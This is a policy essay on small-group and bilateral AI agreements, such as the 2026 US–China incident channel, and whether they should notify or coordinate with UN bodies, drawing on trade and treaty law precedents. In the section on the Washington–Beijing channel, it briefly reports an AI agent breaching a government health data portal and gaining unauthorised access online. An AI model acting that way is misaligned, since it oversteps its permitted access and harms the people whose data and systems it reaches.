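# Regional and small-group AI agreements and their relationship to global governance bodies

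## Small-group AI agreements and the global bodies they might answer to

During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to open a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, took the American terms from a White House fact sheet. *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, gave the Chinese terms. The two versions are nearly the same, except that the White House called the subject "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, and Xinhua called it AI. No other government took part, and the agreement did not require the consent of any global institution.

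The channel is a simple case of a wider practice. States that share a concern about AI can agree on safety rules without waiting for the rest of the world, and so, within limits, can the companies that build the systems. This is faster, but people elsewhere may have to live with the results of an agreement they had no part in. Governments have long faced the question of what such a group should owe to a body that represents everyone, and they have answered it very differently in trade, nuclear safeguards, waste shipments, fisheries and collective security. Some groups owe nothing, others must report their agreements to a global body or consult it, and a few need its permission.

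### The kinds of agreement

*Small-group pact* is a general name for any agreement among a limited number of states. It is a *minilateral agreement* when a few states choose one another for their interest or power in a matter, regardless of geography. The AI work of the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies, is an example. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, the G7 made commitments on safety-by-design and AI-generated child sexual abuse material at its summit in France in the summer of 2026, and discussed sharing information about incidents. France also brought India, Kenya, South Korea, Brazil and Egypt into the discussions, but they did not become members.

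A *regional agreement* joins states of one region. The European Union's AI Act loosely fits this description because, although it is a statute, it rests on treaties among the member states and applies in all of them. A *bilateral agreement* has two parties, like the US–China channel. A *developer pact* is a safety arrangement among AI companies, with or without government backing, such as the accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump at the White House on 29 September 2026.

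A *global body* is an institution open to all states that deals with the pact's subject, whether it only hosts discussion or can make binding decisions. The G20 consists of 19 states, the European Union and the African Union. Its members account for about 85 percent of world output and 75 percent of international trade, according to Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026), a Romanian news report, but it is a club rather than a global body because a state cannot join by asking. The network of national AI safety institutes is also a club, as is, less clearly, the Council of Europe's AI convention, which states outside Europe may join but have no automatic right to. The clearest AI example of a global body is the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

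An *outsider* is any state, company or population that is not party to a pact but may feel its effects. Outsiders matter when judging both a pact's effectiveness and its legitimacy. *Effectiveness* is how far the pact reduces the risk its members made it to reduce, compared with having no pact. The comparison matters because an agreement that covers half the world's leading developers may seem useful compared with no pact but weak compared with an imagined universal treaty. *Legitimacy* can be normative, meaning that an arrangement has the right to make rules, or sociological, meaning that the people concerned believe it has that right, and a pact might have either kind without the other.

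A pact can lose effectiveness through *leakage*, the movement of restricted activity to places or actors that the pact does not bind. American chip policy illustrates the problem, although it is one country's rule and not a pact. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* explains that the new limits extend to overseas data centres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. The earlier restriction on hardware sales had left that rental market open. A pact that limits the training of large models would face a similar problem with any country outside it that has the chips and the electricity.

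### Four relations to a global body

A group can relate to a global body in one of four ways. It may owe the body nothing. Under *notification*, the group tells the body that a pact exists and what it contains, and the pact is valid whatever the body replies. Under a *duty to coordinate*, the group must consult the body, stay compatible with its rules or share work with it, but doesn't need its consent. Under *approval*, a pact can take effect only once the body has consented.

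| Relation | What the group must do | Who can stop the pact | When it may start |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Nothing towards the global body | Only its own members | When the members choose |
| Notification | Tell the body that the pact exists and what it contains | Only its own members; the body may comment | When the members choose, though a rule may set a deadline for the notice |
| Coordination | Consult the body, keep the pact compatible with its rules, or share work with it | Only its own members; outsiders may complain that the group has neglected its duty | After any consultation that the duty requires |
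| Approval, with veto where the body decides by consensus | Submit the pact and wait | The body, by refusing; under consensus, any one of its members | Once the body has consented |

When a body must approve a pact, each member has a *veto*, the power to block the decision alone, only if the body decides by consensus. If it decides by majority vote, no single state has that power. The difference would be large for an AI pact between rivals. Washington and Beijing would need to persuade most governments under majority rule, but under consensus they would need to satisfy every one, including any that wanted to trade its agreement for something unrelated.

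The table is ordered by degree of control, which only roughly matches the burden on the group. An approval rule under which silence counts as consent after thirty days could delay a group less than an open-ended duty to consult. The burden therefore depends heavily on deadlines and voting rules, and two people who both favour "coordination" may mean quite different things by it.

### The United Nations bodies

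The UN General Assembly, where every member state has a seat, created two global institutions on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). It had promised both in the Global Digital Compact, an annex to its Pact for the Future of September 2024.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General recommends them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, UN employees are ineligible, and candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. The members' main task is to write an annual summary report that synthesises and analyses existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The Assembly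 wanted the report to be "policy-relevant but non‑prescriptive", so members may describe a danger but have no mandate to tell governments how to respond. They may also write thematic briefs, set up working groups and consult outside experts informally. They present the report at the Global Dialogue and update the Assembly up to twice a year.

The Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance is an annual meeting of governments and other stakeholders that lasts up to two days. Two Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. The Assembly listed seven subjects for the Dialogue, including safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in capacity between countries, human rights and open-source software. Another of the seven, the "interoperability and compatibility" of different approaches to AI governance, bears directly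 on small-group pacts. Before the first session, Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN in New York and a Co-Chair of that session, presented the Dialogue as a universal forum. Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* lists connecting existing initiatives as one of the Dialogue's aims.

The first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Perhaps one figure counts registrations and the other attendance. By either count, more than four in five of the UN's 193 members sent someone, a share that no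 other AI forum open to governments is likely to match.

López and her fellow Co-Chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published their 18-page summary on 8 September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the areas of emerging convergence they identified include AI's promise for development and the persistent divides in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills. The protection of children also came up repeatedly. Delegations were further apart on other matters. An EJIL: Talk! analysis of their written statements found no reference to human rights in those of Türkiye, Japan, or the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, whereas the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly invoked human rights law. It also found very little about which forum should keep AI development from becoming a risk to peace or security. It identified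 universal access to the technology as the theme on which commitments seemed possible.

In practice, a duty towards the Dialogue would mean that the members of a pact on dangerous capabilities bring it to a forum whose participants agree most readily about access and capacity. They might get useful questions about who benefits from the pact, but they would be less likely to get a technical verdict on whether its safety measures work. The Panel's members might be able to form such a verdict, but the Panel has instructions not to prescribe.

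### Discussion without power

Resolution 79/325 gives neither the Panel nor the Dialogue the power to approve an agreement, forbid a practice or inspect a laboratory. The Assembly described the Dialogue as a platform for discussing cooperation and sharing best practices. The Panel's tasks are to assess, report and explain, and its members have no right to demand data from a government or a developer. The Assembly also limited both bodies to the non-military domain. Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) judged the new arrangements "mostly powerless" because they lack means of enforcement. It also questioned their funding, since the secretariat would apparently depend on voluntary contributions, some from technology firms.

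Some commentators defend, or at least excuse, the UN forums' lack of power. Chatham House itself pointed out that norms can matter without being binding, and thought the forums could support "smaller side talks on AI". According to EJIL: Talk!, the Dialogue leaves the G7, the G20 and the OECD, the organisation of mostly wealthy economies, in place and gives governments a space to compare their approaches and sometimes make them compatible. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes a trade-off in the design, in which the inclusiveness that makes the process legitimate also makes it hard for all countries to agree on more than the lowest common denominator. On that view, giving a universal forum a veto over small-group agreements would make those agreements harder to reach too. Someone more concerned about the countries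 outside these groups could reply that a forum without power lets them speak but does little else for them. Both points are fair, and evidence from other fields bears on which matters more.

The Dialogue, as it now works, meets too rarely for governments to seek its approval for their agreements. Its second session is in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, 300 days after the first one closed. If the September agreement between the United States and China had needed consent from that session, the two governments would have waited more than seven months to open an emergency line.

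### From October to December 2026

In the autumn, more happened between the two governments than at the UN. Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) reports that on 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the dialogue with China to include an exchange of practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, alongside the summit of Asia-Pacific economies. According to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The next day Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, noted that nobody had explained what the guardrails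 would contain, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

Also on 20 November, Bessent told the television channel CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the written statements released after the talks do not contain this understanding. This is a difficulty for anyone who wants small groups to report to the UN, because the two countries have no text to submit. The resolution also excludes military AI from the Dialogue, the only universal forum on AI, so that forum cannot discuss what may be the two countries' most important agreement on AI.

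The follow-up round of the bilateral dialogue was scheduled for 27 November. The Taiwanese news site United Daily News (聯合新聞網), in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, reported that officials were preparing it within the two countries' framework for economic and trade consultations, with Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng as the leads. Public reporting at the start of December does not make clear whether the round took place that day or what resulted.

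The United States has opposed new international oversight of AI. A White House official said it would press G20 members not to establish new bodies for this purpose, Stan (2026) reported on 1 September in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. Trump has since declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA. The G20's leaders meet in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The American presidency has cut the group's 16 working groups to four tracks and made innovation in AI and advanced manufacturing one of three main themes, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. A proposal for a global AI regulator is unlikely there. The next fixed UN date is still the New York session in May.

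### A body that might be built

No existing global body can approve or refuse an AI pact, so governments would have to create one before any approval rule could apply. The General Assembly could not do this alone, because under the UN Charter its resolutions on such matters are only recommendations. A power to stop pacts would need either a treaty or a decision of the Security Council, where the United States and China each hold a veto. An approval rule could therefore cover those two countries only if they had already accepted it. Whatever the merits of such a rule, its advocates have to explain why the states it would restrain most should accept it.

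Lighter duties need much less, because the Dialogue's mandate on compatibility already gives its Co-Chairs a reason to invite the members of a pact to present its text and answer questions. A government could do this voluntarily next May. The Panel's members could also review published research on whether such pacts reduce risk. The Assembly has asked the Co-Chairs of the New York session to hold consultations among governments and agree "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance, which could include an expectation that small groups report what they have agreed. Those understandings feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when member states may also decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

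## Freedom to agree, with a duty to notify

Governments may make treaties with whichever partners they choose and on almost any subject, and no world body has a general power to stop them. The few exceptions include agreements to commit genocide or to attack another state, which are void under international law. A treaty also cannot bind a state that has not consented to it. If five countries agreed to limit the size of AI training runs, the limit would not apply to a sixth.

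The pact might still affect the sixth country. Chip makers in the five might stop supplying it, or a company trying to escape the limit might build its data centre there. The general law of treaties gives the sixth country no say over these effects and, except in a few situations, no right to advance notice of the pact. It can rely only on a handful of disclosure rules, which governments wrote long before anyone proposed an AI agreement.

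### Registration at the United Nations

Article 102 of the United Nations Charter requires member states to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN Secretariat "as soon as possible", and the Secretariat publishes it. A state may not invoke an unregistered agreement before any UN organ, including the International Court of Justice.

The penalty for not registering a treaty used to be heavier. Many people blamed secret alliances for the First World War, and under Article 18 of the League of Nations Covenant of 1919 no treaty was binding until a member had registered it. The UN Charter kept the duty to register but no longer made a treaty's validity depend on it. In 1994 the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute between Qatar and Bahrain over minutes that their foreign ministers had signed in 1990. Qatar had waited about six months to register the minutes, and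 Bahrain used the delay to argue that they were not a treaty. The Court confirmed that late registration had no effect on validity and held that the minutes were binding.

Losing access to the Court would hurt a state that expected to sue its partners. It would be almost no penalty for two rival governments that had quietly agreed when to warn each other about a rogue AI system, because they would not plan to sue each other.

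Registration also comes late, because officials can register a treaty only after it has entered into force between at least two parties. The General Assembly set this procedure in resolution 97 (I), as the United Nations' *Note du Secrétariat* (2021) records. Officials don't assess the documents they receive. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretariat* explains that registration is meant to publicize a document, and that it doesn't turn the document into a treaty or give a party any status it lacked before. The obligation to register rests on the member states, so the Secretariat can't publish a treaty if none of the parties sends the text.

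Article 103 of the Charter concerns conflicts between agreements. Where a state's obligations under the Charter clash with its obligations under any other agreement, the Charter obligations prevail. Because UN members must carry out the Security Council's binding decisions, a Council order to disclose the details of an AI incident would override a secrecy clause in a pact. This limit depends on the Council acting, however, and the United States and China can each prevent that. (Separate rules, in Articles 52 to 54, cover regional arrangements for peace and security.)

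### Side agreements under a wider treaty

The law is stricter when the members of a small group already belong to a wider treaty on the same subject. According to the legal commentary *Agreements to modify multilateral treaties between certain of the parties only*, amending a treaty with many parties is slow and sometimes impossible. A few parties may therefore prefer to change it among themselves, sometimes because they want a higher standard than the rest will accept.

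Article 41 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the main treaty on how treaties work, governs these side agreements. Parties may make one if the wider treaty provides for it, but not if the wider treaty prohibits the change. If the wider treaty is silent, the change must not affect the other parties' enjoyment of their rights or performance of their obligations. It also must not relate to a provision if departing from that provision would be incompatible with carrying out the treaty's object and purpose as a whole.

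The group must also notify the other parties of its intention to conclude the agreement and of the change it would make, unless the wider treaty provides for such agreements and sets a different rule. This notice therefore comes before registration at the UN, but it goes only to the other parties.

Suppose a hundred states have signed a treaty that bans training any AI model with more than 10²⁷ operations (the individual calculations in a training run). The treaty does not mention side agreements. Three parties, A, B and C, are worried about dangerous capabilities and agree among themselves to a lower cap of 10²⁶.

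This agreement passes because every other party may still train up to 10²⁷ operations, and A, B and C, by staying under the lower cap, comply with the limit they agreed with everyone else. It also serves the treaty's purpose of holding down training compute. The three must still tell the other parties what they intend to do before doing it.

The result could change if A, B and C also refuse to rent computing power to any party that trains above 10²⁶ operations. If the global treaty guarantees its parties fair access to computing power, the refusal interferes with a treaty right, and Article 41 forbids it. Without that guarantee, the refusal may do just as much damage, but Article 41 doesn't help the other parties because it protects their rights and obligations under the treaty, not their wider interests.

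If A, B and C instead agree on a *higher* cap of 10²⁸ operations, their agreement fails both conditions. Each party accepted the limit because the others did, so the remaining 97 lose the restraint that the three owed them, and the provision that the treaty exists to enforce stops working. Notifying the other parties would not fix this. The Vienna Convention does not declare such an agreement void, so the other parties would have to treat it as a breach, demand that the three stop and perhaps suspend their own compliance, which would mean more large training runs.

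The three parties might try something less blatant. Each could train a model with just under 10²⁷ operations, and they could then combine the results in one system that took nearly 3 × 10²⁷. Whether they had modified the treaty, broken it or found a gap in it would depend on how the treaty defined a training run. Advance notice is probably most useful in a case like this, because the other parties could dispute their interpretation before anyone had spent billions on it.

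No treaty on training compute exists, so for now Article 41 serves as a model. Drafters sometimes write their own versions of it. Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, for example, EU member states apply EU rules in their dealings with one another, as long as they respect the convention's object and purpose.

### Commitments that are not treaties

Many AI arrangements between governments, such as summit declarations, are political commitments, which the participants mean to keep but do not intend to be legally binding. Article 102 does not cover these commitments, and neither does Article 41, because governments cannot change a treaty by a promise with no legal force. Article 103 ranks legal obligations, so it has little bearing on political commitments either.

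Governments can disclose non-binding commitments too. When 35 states signed the Helsinki Final Act on European security in 1975, they stated in the text that it was not eligible for registration under Article 102 of the UN Charter, but they asked Finland to send it to the UN Secretary-General for circulation to every member state. This is a useful precedent for AI because governments that want the flexibility of a non-binding agreement can still share its text.

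Binding and non-binding commitments are not always easy to tell apart. The International Court of Justice treated signed minutes as a binding agreement over Bahrain's objection. Unwritten agreements are even harder to classify. The Vienna Convention's rules do not cover them, but Article 3 preserves whatever legal force they have.

The understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi on military AI appears in no written statement, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what they agreed on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, quoted by The Straits Times, described it in two ways in the same interview. In one version, humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. An AI system that picked a single vehicle as a target would fall under the first version but possibly not the second. The two governments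 might themselves give different answers about which version the presidents agreed on.

Domestic law fills part of the gap. Since 2023 the US State Department has had to send Congress the texts of not only binding agreements but also non-binding instruments likely to have a significant impact on foreign policy, though this duty applies only where a text exists.

### What a notice can do

Notifying a global body of an agreement lets outsiders prepare. If A, B and C reported their lower cap, a neighbouring state would know to expect enquiries from companies looking to train elsewhere. Outsiders could also comment, for example by pointing out that the members' definition of a training run omits a technique that other laboratories already use. Lawyers could check the text for conflicts with other obligations, such as trade commitments, before a dispute arose. Over the years, researchers could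 use the notices to see which pacts their members had strengthened, neglected or quietly dropped.

The duty to notify depends on members reporting their agreements truthfully and on time. A secretariat that receives the text of a pact learns what the members promised but not whether they are keeping the promise. Its staff cannot delay the pact or make the members answer questions, and if two governments choose not to report a pact, the staff may never learn that it exists. People may also mistake a UN document number for UN approval, which is presumably why the Secretariat is careful to say that registration implies no judgement.

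### How trade review became notification

Trade has the longest record of small groups reporting to a global body. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) rests on the rule that a country that lowers a tariff for one member must lower it for all. Article XXIV makes an exception for customs unions and free-trade areas, whose members remove tariffs among themselves. One condition, in paragraph 5, is that the tariffs and other rules a new customs union applies to the remaining GATT members may not, on the whole, be higher or more restrictive than those its members applied before.

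The drafters meant other members to review these agreements, so countries planning one had to notify them promptly and supply enough information for reports and recommendations. The reviewers had more power over interim agreements, under which countries form a customs union or free-trade area in stages. If they found the plan unlikely to succeed within a reasonable period, they had to recommend changes. Under paragraph 7 of *Article XXIV*, the parties could not then keep the agreement or put it into force unless they were prepared to make those changes.

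Working parties, which were committees of interested GATT members, carried out the reviews. GATT's notice *Agreement on the Establishment of a Customs Union* (1993) shows how this worked. Czechoslovakia had split in two, and the Czech and Slovak republics had been operating a customs union since 1 January. In May the GATT Council set up a working party to examine it. Every member received the text of the agreement and had until 2 July, 39 days after the date of the notice, to send in written questions.

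The reviewers concluded that this union met the rules, which was rare. Published counts of such findings differ. The WTO Secretariat's 1995 study *Regionalism and the World Trading System* gives six among the 69 working parties that had reported by January of that year. Jeffrey Schott, an American trade economist, had counted four in 1989, and some later accounts mention only the Czech–Slovak case. Schott's count is lower partly because he wrote before Czechoslovakia broke up. The count of one probably includes only explicit findings of full conformity. Six of 69 seems the best figure to use because it comes with a total. It is also the highest count, yet it still means that fewer than one working party in eleven agreed that the agreement complied. Schott also found that no working party had ever condemned an agreement. Reports usually set out both sides' opinions and left the question open.

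The working parties decided by consensus, and the countries whose agreement was under review took part, so a finding against an agreement needed the consent of its own members, who were unlikely to give it. Many of the other members had regional agreements of their own, or expected to, and so had reason to be lenient. The largest early case set a pattern. When GATT members examined the Treaty of Rome, which created the European Economic Community, they put aside the question of its legality in 1958 and never reached a verdict.

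The World Trade Organization (WTO), which took over from GATT in 1995, inherited this problem. Governments had clarified some of the terms, and under the WTO's *Understanding on the Interpretation of Article XXIV* the transition to a full customs union or free-trade area should take more than ten years only in exceptional cases. In 1996 they replaced the separate working parties with one Committee on Regional Trade Agreements. The committee also worked by consensus, and in the following decade its members did not agree on a single report about whether an agreement complied with the rules. During the Doha Round of trade talks, a WTO paper listed the matters in dispute, including the adequacy of the examinations, the burden of proof and the right of dispute panels to judge compatibility. Members also had a new reason for caution, because WTO panels could issue binding rulings and a critical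 sentence in a committee report might be used in a later case.

In December 2006 the members adopted a Transparency Mechanism, on a provisional basis, and largely stopped trying to reach verdicts. Countries negotiating a regional agreement are to try to announce the fact early. They must notify the agreement no later than directly after ratification, and before they start giving each other preferences. They then supply trade and tariff data, normally within ten weeks, and the WTO Secretariat writes a factual presentation of the agreement. Other members send written questions and discuss the agreement at one formal meeting, normally within a year of the notice. The Secretariat has to avoid value judgements, and nobody may use its presentation as a basis for a legal dispute. (Adding a small-group agreement to the WTO's own rulebook is another matter and needs consensus.)

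Outsiders gained a good deal from this, because they now get comparable information about each agreement from staff who are not party to it. Exporters can look up the tariffs their competitors pay, and a small trade ministry no longer has to assemble the facts alone. But outsiders lost the prospect of a collective finding that an agreement broke the rules, and the bargaining power it might have given them. Article XXIV remains in force, so the power to recommend changes still exists in law, but in practice members rely on the newer procedure.

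Outsiders lost little with the old review, which had endorsed six agreements and condemned none. They also kept two protections. A country that joins a customs union and wants to raise a tariff above its promised ceiling must first negotiate over compensation. Members can also bring a dispute, as India did after Turkey limited imports of Indian textiles on forming a customs union with the European Communities. India won in 1999, when the WTO's Appellate Body held that a country relying on Article XXIV has to show that it meets the conditions. Disputes have offered less protection since December 2019, when the Appellate Body lost its quorum, because a losing party can now block a ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case.

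India's case bears directly on AI pacts. Outsiders did best where the rules gave them a definite claim and a court to hear it, and notification mattered mainly because they learned from it that they had a claim. Reporting an AI pact to the UN's Global Dialogue would give outsiders the information, but they would currently have no comparable claim.

### Choices in designing the duty

Governments that wanted AI pacts reported would have to settle several practical matters, and existing rules show how much the answers can vary.

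| Rule | When notice is due | What members send | What the recipient does | If members fail to notify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| League Covenant, Article 18 | At once | Full text | Registers and publishes | The treaty does not bind |
| UN Charter, Article 102 | As soon as possible, once in force | Full text | Registers and publishes, without judgement | Parties cannot invoke it before UN organs |
| Vienna Convention, Article 41 | Before concluding the agreement | The intention and the planned change | Other parties may object | No stated penalty |
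| WTO mechanism of 2006 | By ratification, before preferences begin | Full text, then data | Secretariat describes, members question | No automatic penalty |

Notice before signature gives outsiders a chance to influence the text. It also gives opponents time to lobby against it, and two rivals who have just managed to agree may not want to reopen negotiations. Notice afterwards is easier to obtain, but by then members have the least reason to listen to comments. A compromise would be to announce the subject when negotiations begin and send the text on signature, roughly as WTO members do. For an emergency pact, notice a few days after signature might be the most anyone could expect.

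The next choice is whether members must submit the full text or only a summary. A summary protects sensitive details, but the members write it and will naturally describe their pact favorably. A fixed deadline, such as "within thirty days of signature", lets journalists and others see exactly when a government is late, which they can't do if the rule is "as soon as possible".

A secretariat could file the text, or it could also write a neutral description and point out possible conflicts with other agreements. The description would be much more useful to governments with few AI specialists, but someone has to pay for the staff, and members of a pact may see a list of conflicts as an implicit judgement. The WTO addressed this by forbidding value judgements in the description and barring its use in litigation. The United States and China would probably require the same restrictions before cooperating.

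If the members of a pact fail to notify the global body, the penalty could range from none to the League's rule that the pact does not bind. The League's rule would be perverse for a safety agreement, because it would release the members from their promises. Publishing the names of governments that miss the deadline seems more sensible. If the global body fails to reply, the pact continues, and the rule should state this. Some competition rules let a company agreement stand if the authority did not oppose it within a fixed time, but in those cases the authority had the power to object. If a UN forum's silence counted as approval, the forum would be approving pacts that its members might never have read.

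### The case for stopping at notification

Supporters of requiring only notification can argue that it is fast. Members can send the text to the UN and begin work on the day they sign it, and no outsider can delay them. A group that discloses its agreement may also attract less suspicion than one that does not. This matters to allies of the great powers, who might otherwise assume that a private deal was made at their expense.

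Political feasibility is probably the bigger consideration. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote after the September summit that talks on the technology "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A government with that attitude will not accept a veto, but it might accept a duty to publish what it has already agreed. Someone who shares Kratsios's concern could object that even a filing requirement is a first step towards control. In trade, at least, governments moved in the opposite direction, from a power to demand changes to a factual summary and a meeting.

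Critics reply that notices are often late or empty. The WTO Secretariat keeps a list of regional trade agreements that are in force but that members have not notified, even though tariffs are public and companies complain about them. AI pacts would be easier to hide. One remedy is to let others report when a government doesn't. In 2018 the United States filed its own account of India's support for wheat and rice farmers with the WTO because it considered India's figures too low. An AI equivalent would let any state, and perhaps researchers too, tell the UN about a pact that its members had not disclosed. This would work for agreements that leak or have visible effects but would do little about the rest.

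Secrecy is a harder problem. A pact under which members verify each other's training limits might contain the location of data centres, the timing of inspections, the methods for detecting hidden chips and the tests of whether a model can help make a weapon. Publishing these details could help a member cheat or a criminal attack. Arms controllers have dealt with this by separating the rules from the data. Under New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, the text was public and the United States published overall totals, while the two governments kept their detailed exchanges confidential. An AI pact could do the same, with a public text and a confidential annex whose existence the members disclose. Outsiders would have to trust that the annex was consistent with the text, and a secretariat that had not read it could not confirm this for them.

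A duty to report only written pacts could also lead some governments to make spoken ones instead. The duty would therefore need to cover political commitments, as US law now does in part, and to require a short written record of any understanding that the participants intend to act on. No UN body could enforce that against two presidents talking in private, but it could become awkward for a government to claim credit for an agreement on television and then decline to write it down.

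Notification still leaves outsiders without power over a pact that harms them. This is easy to accept when members only restrain themselves, as with the lower cap. It is much harder to accept when an agreement loosens a shared limit, as the higher cap would, or closes a market, as the refusal to rent computing power would. Supporters of notification alone have to argue that outsiders can use the press, trade measures or the courts to act on what they learn.

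### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Under the incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026, the two governments are to notify each other of events, but they have no stated duty to notify anyone else of the events or the channel's rules. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent described the aim as a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

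Nearly everything about how the channel would work is unsettled or unpublished. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, according to Stan, who adds that American negotiators had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. The Chinese foreign ministry's statement was one page long and gave few details, Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash would count as an incident, and who would be at each end of the line.

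Analysts described to VOA how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thought a likely trigger would be an autonomous AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Each government would first need a domestic system that obliged large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said the two leaders should quickly learn of anything affecting nuclear command systems. Triolo also warned that the channel's survival would depend on how well both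 sides protected sensitive information.

That last point is the best argument for keeping the channel private. The channel is valuable because the other side hears early, and a government will hesitate to admit that one of its companies has lost control of a system if the admission may be public the next day. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche asked how either government could otherwise assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents was not a deliberate attack. Confidentiality makes that assurance easier to give.

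The same argument does not justify keeping the *rules* confidential. When the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, the agreement appeared in the UN's published treaty series, including an annex on the routes of the telegraph and radio circuits, while the conversations stayed private. Washington and Beijing could also publish their rules once they have agreed on a definition of an incident, a threshold and a list of contact offices, leaving out anything that would help an attacker.

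Publication would also show whether the two governments think they have agreed on the same thing. Neither the channel nor the joint guardrails that President Trump announced the next day appear in the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The omission may mean nothing, since such accounts are always selective. But a channel with no published terms depends heavily on good relations between the two leaders, and their current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

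Other countries have a more immediate interest in the channel between the United States and China. One of the incidents that made the case for it was an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health data portal, which VOA reported. Had the channel existed, nothing in its known terms would have required either government to warn Australia. A 1986 convention, concluded five months after the Chernobyl disaster, requires a state to notify, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, the countries that a nuclear accident may physically affect. The United States and China could add a similar promise to their own arrangement without seeking anyone else's approval.

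## A duty to coordinate with the global body

A duty to coordinate goes further than a duty to notify. Even if the United States and China promised to warn Australia of an AI incident, Australia would have no part in deciding how their channel worked.

The duty can take three forms. Members may have to *consult* the global body, explaining a plan and considering the replies before acting on it. This may take a few weeks and change nothing. They may have to meet a *common minimum*, a standard in the global rules that their own rules must at least match. Such a minimum limits what they can agree on. Or they may have to *share work*, so that inspectors or testers from the global body and the group use each other's results. Sharing work is possible only if the global body has trained staff and a right of entry, and no universal AI body has either.

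### One body or many

Justifying a duty to coordinate requires evidence that separate bodies cause problems when no one requires them to coordinate. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, looked for evidence in the history of trade, environmental and security treaties. They defined centralisation as the degree to which a single global institution handles a set of issues. Trade is near the centralised end of their scale because the WTO covers most of it, while environmental protection, with its hundreds of agreements, is much nearer the other end.

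Having many bodies duplicates work. Governments that belong to many environmental agreements must send delegates to each set of meetings and report to each secretariat. Rich countries can afford this more easily than poor ones, and campaign groups often can't afford it at all. Separate AI bodies would also compete for the same few machine-learning specialists.

Separate bodies can also work against each other. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out gases that destroy the ozone layer and encouraged industry to switch to hydrofluorocarbons, which do not damage the layer but are potent greenhouse gases. Many of the same governments soon began negotiating elsewhere to cut greenhouse gases. They did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until 2016.

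A third problem is *forum shopping*, in which states or companies take a matter to whichever body suits them. When developing countries raised intellectual property at the UN's trade and development conference, richer states moved the subject to another UN agency and then into the trade talks that produced the WTO. The United States has led most successful moves of this kind. Cihon and colleagues thought AI companies might do something similar, since leading firms had joined an OECD expert group but seemed to give UN meetings less priority.

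They took the case for many bodies just as seriously, beginning with speed. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree on cutting tariffs by 26 percent, while in the round of talks that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree on 38 percent. A single institution is also brittle, because if it fails there is nothing to fall back on, whereas many small ones would all have to fail at once. Lobbyists need to win over only one body. (On the other hand, a large company can send people to every forum and a small charity cannot, so having many bodies is no sure protection.)

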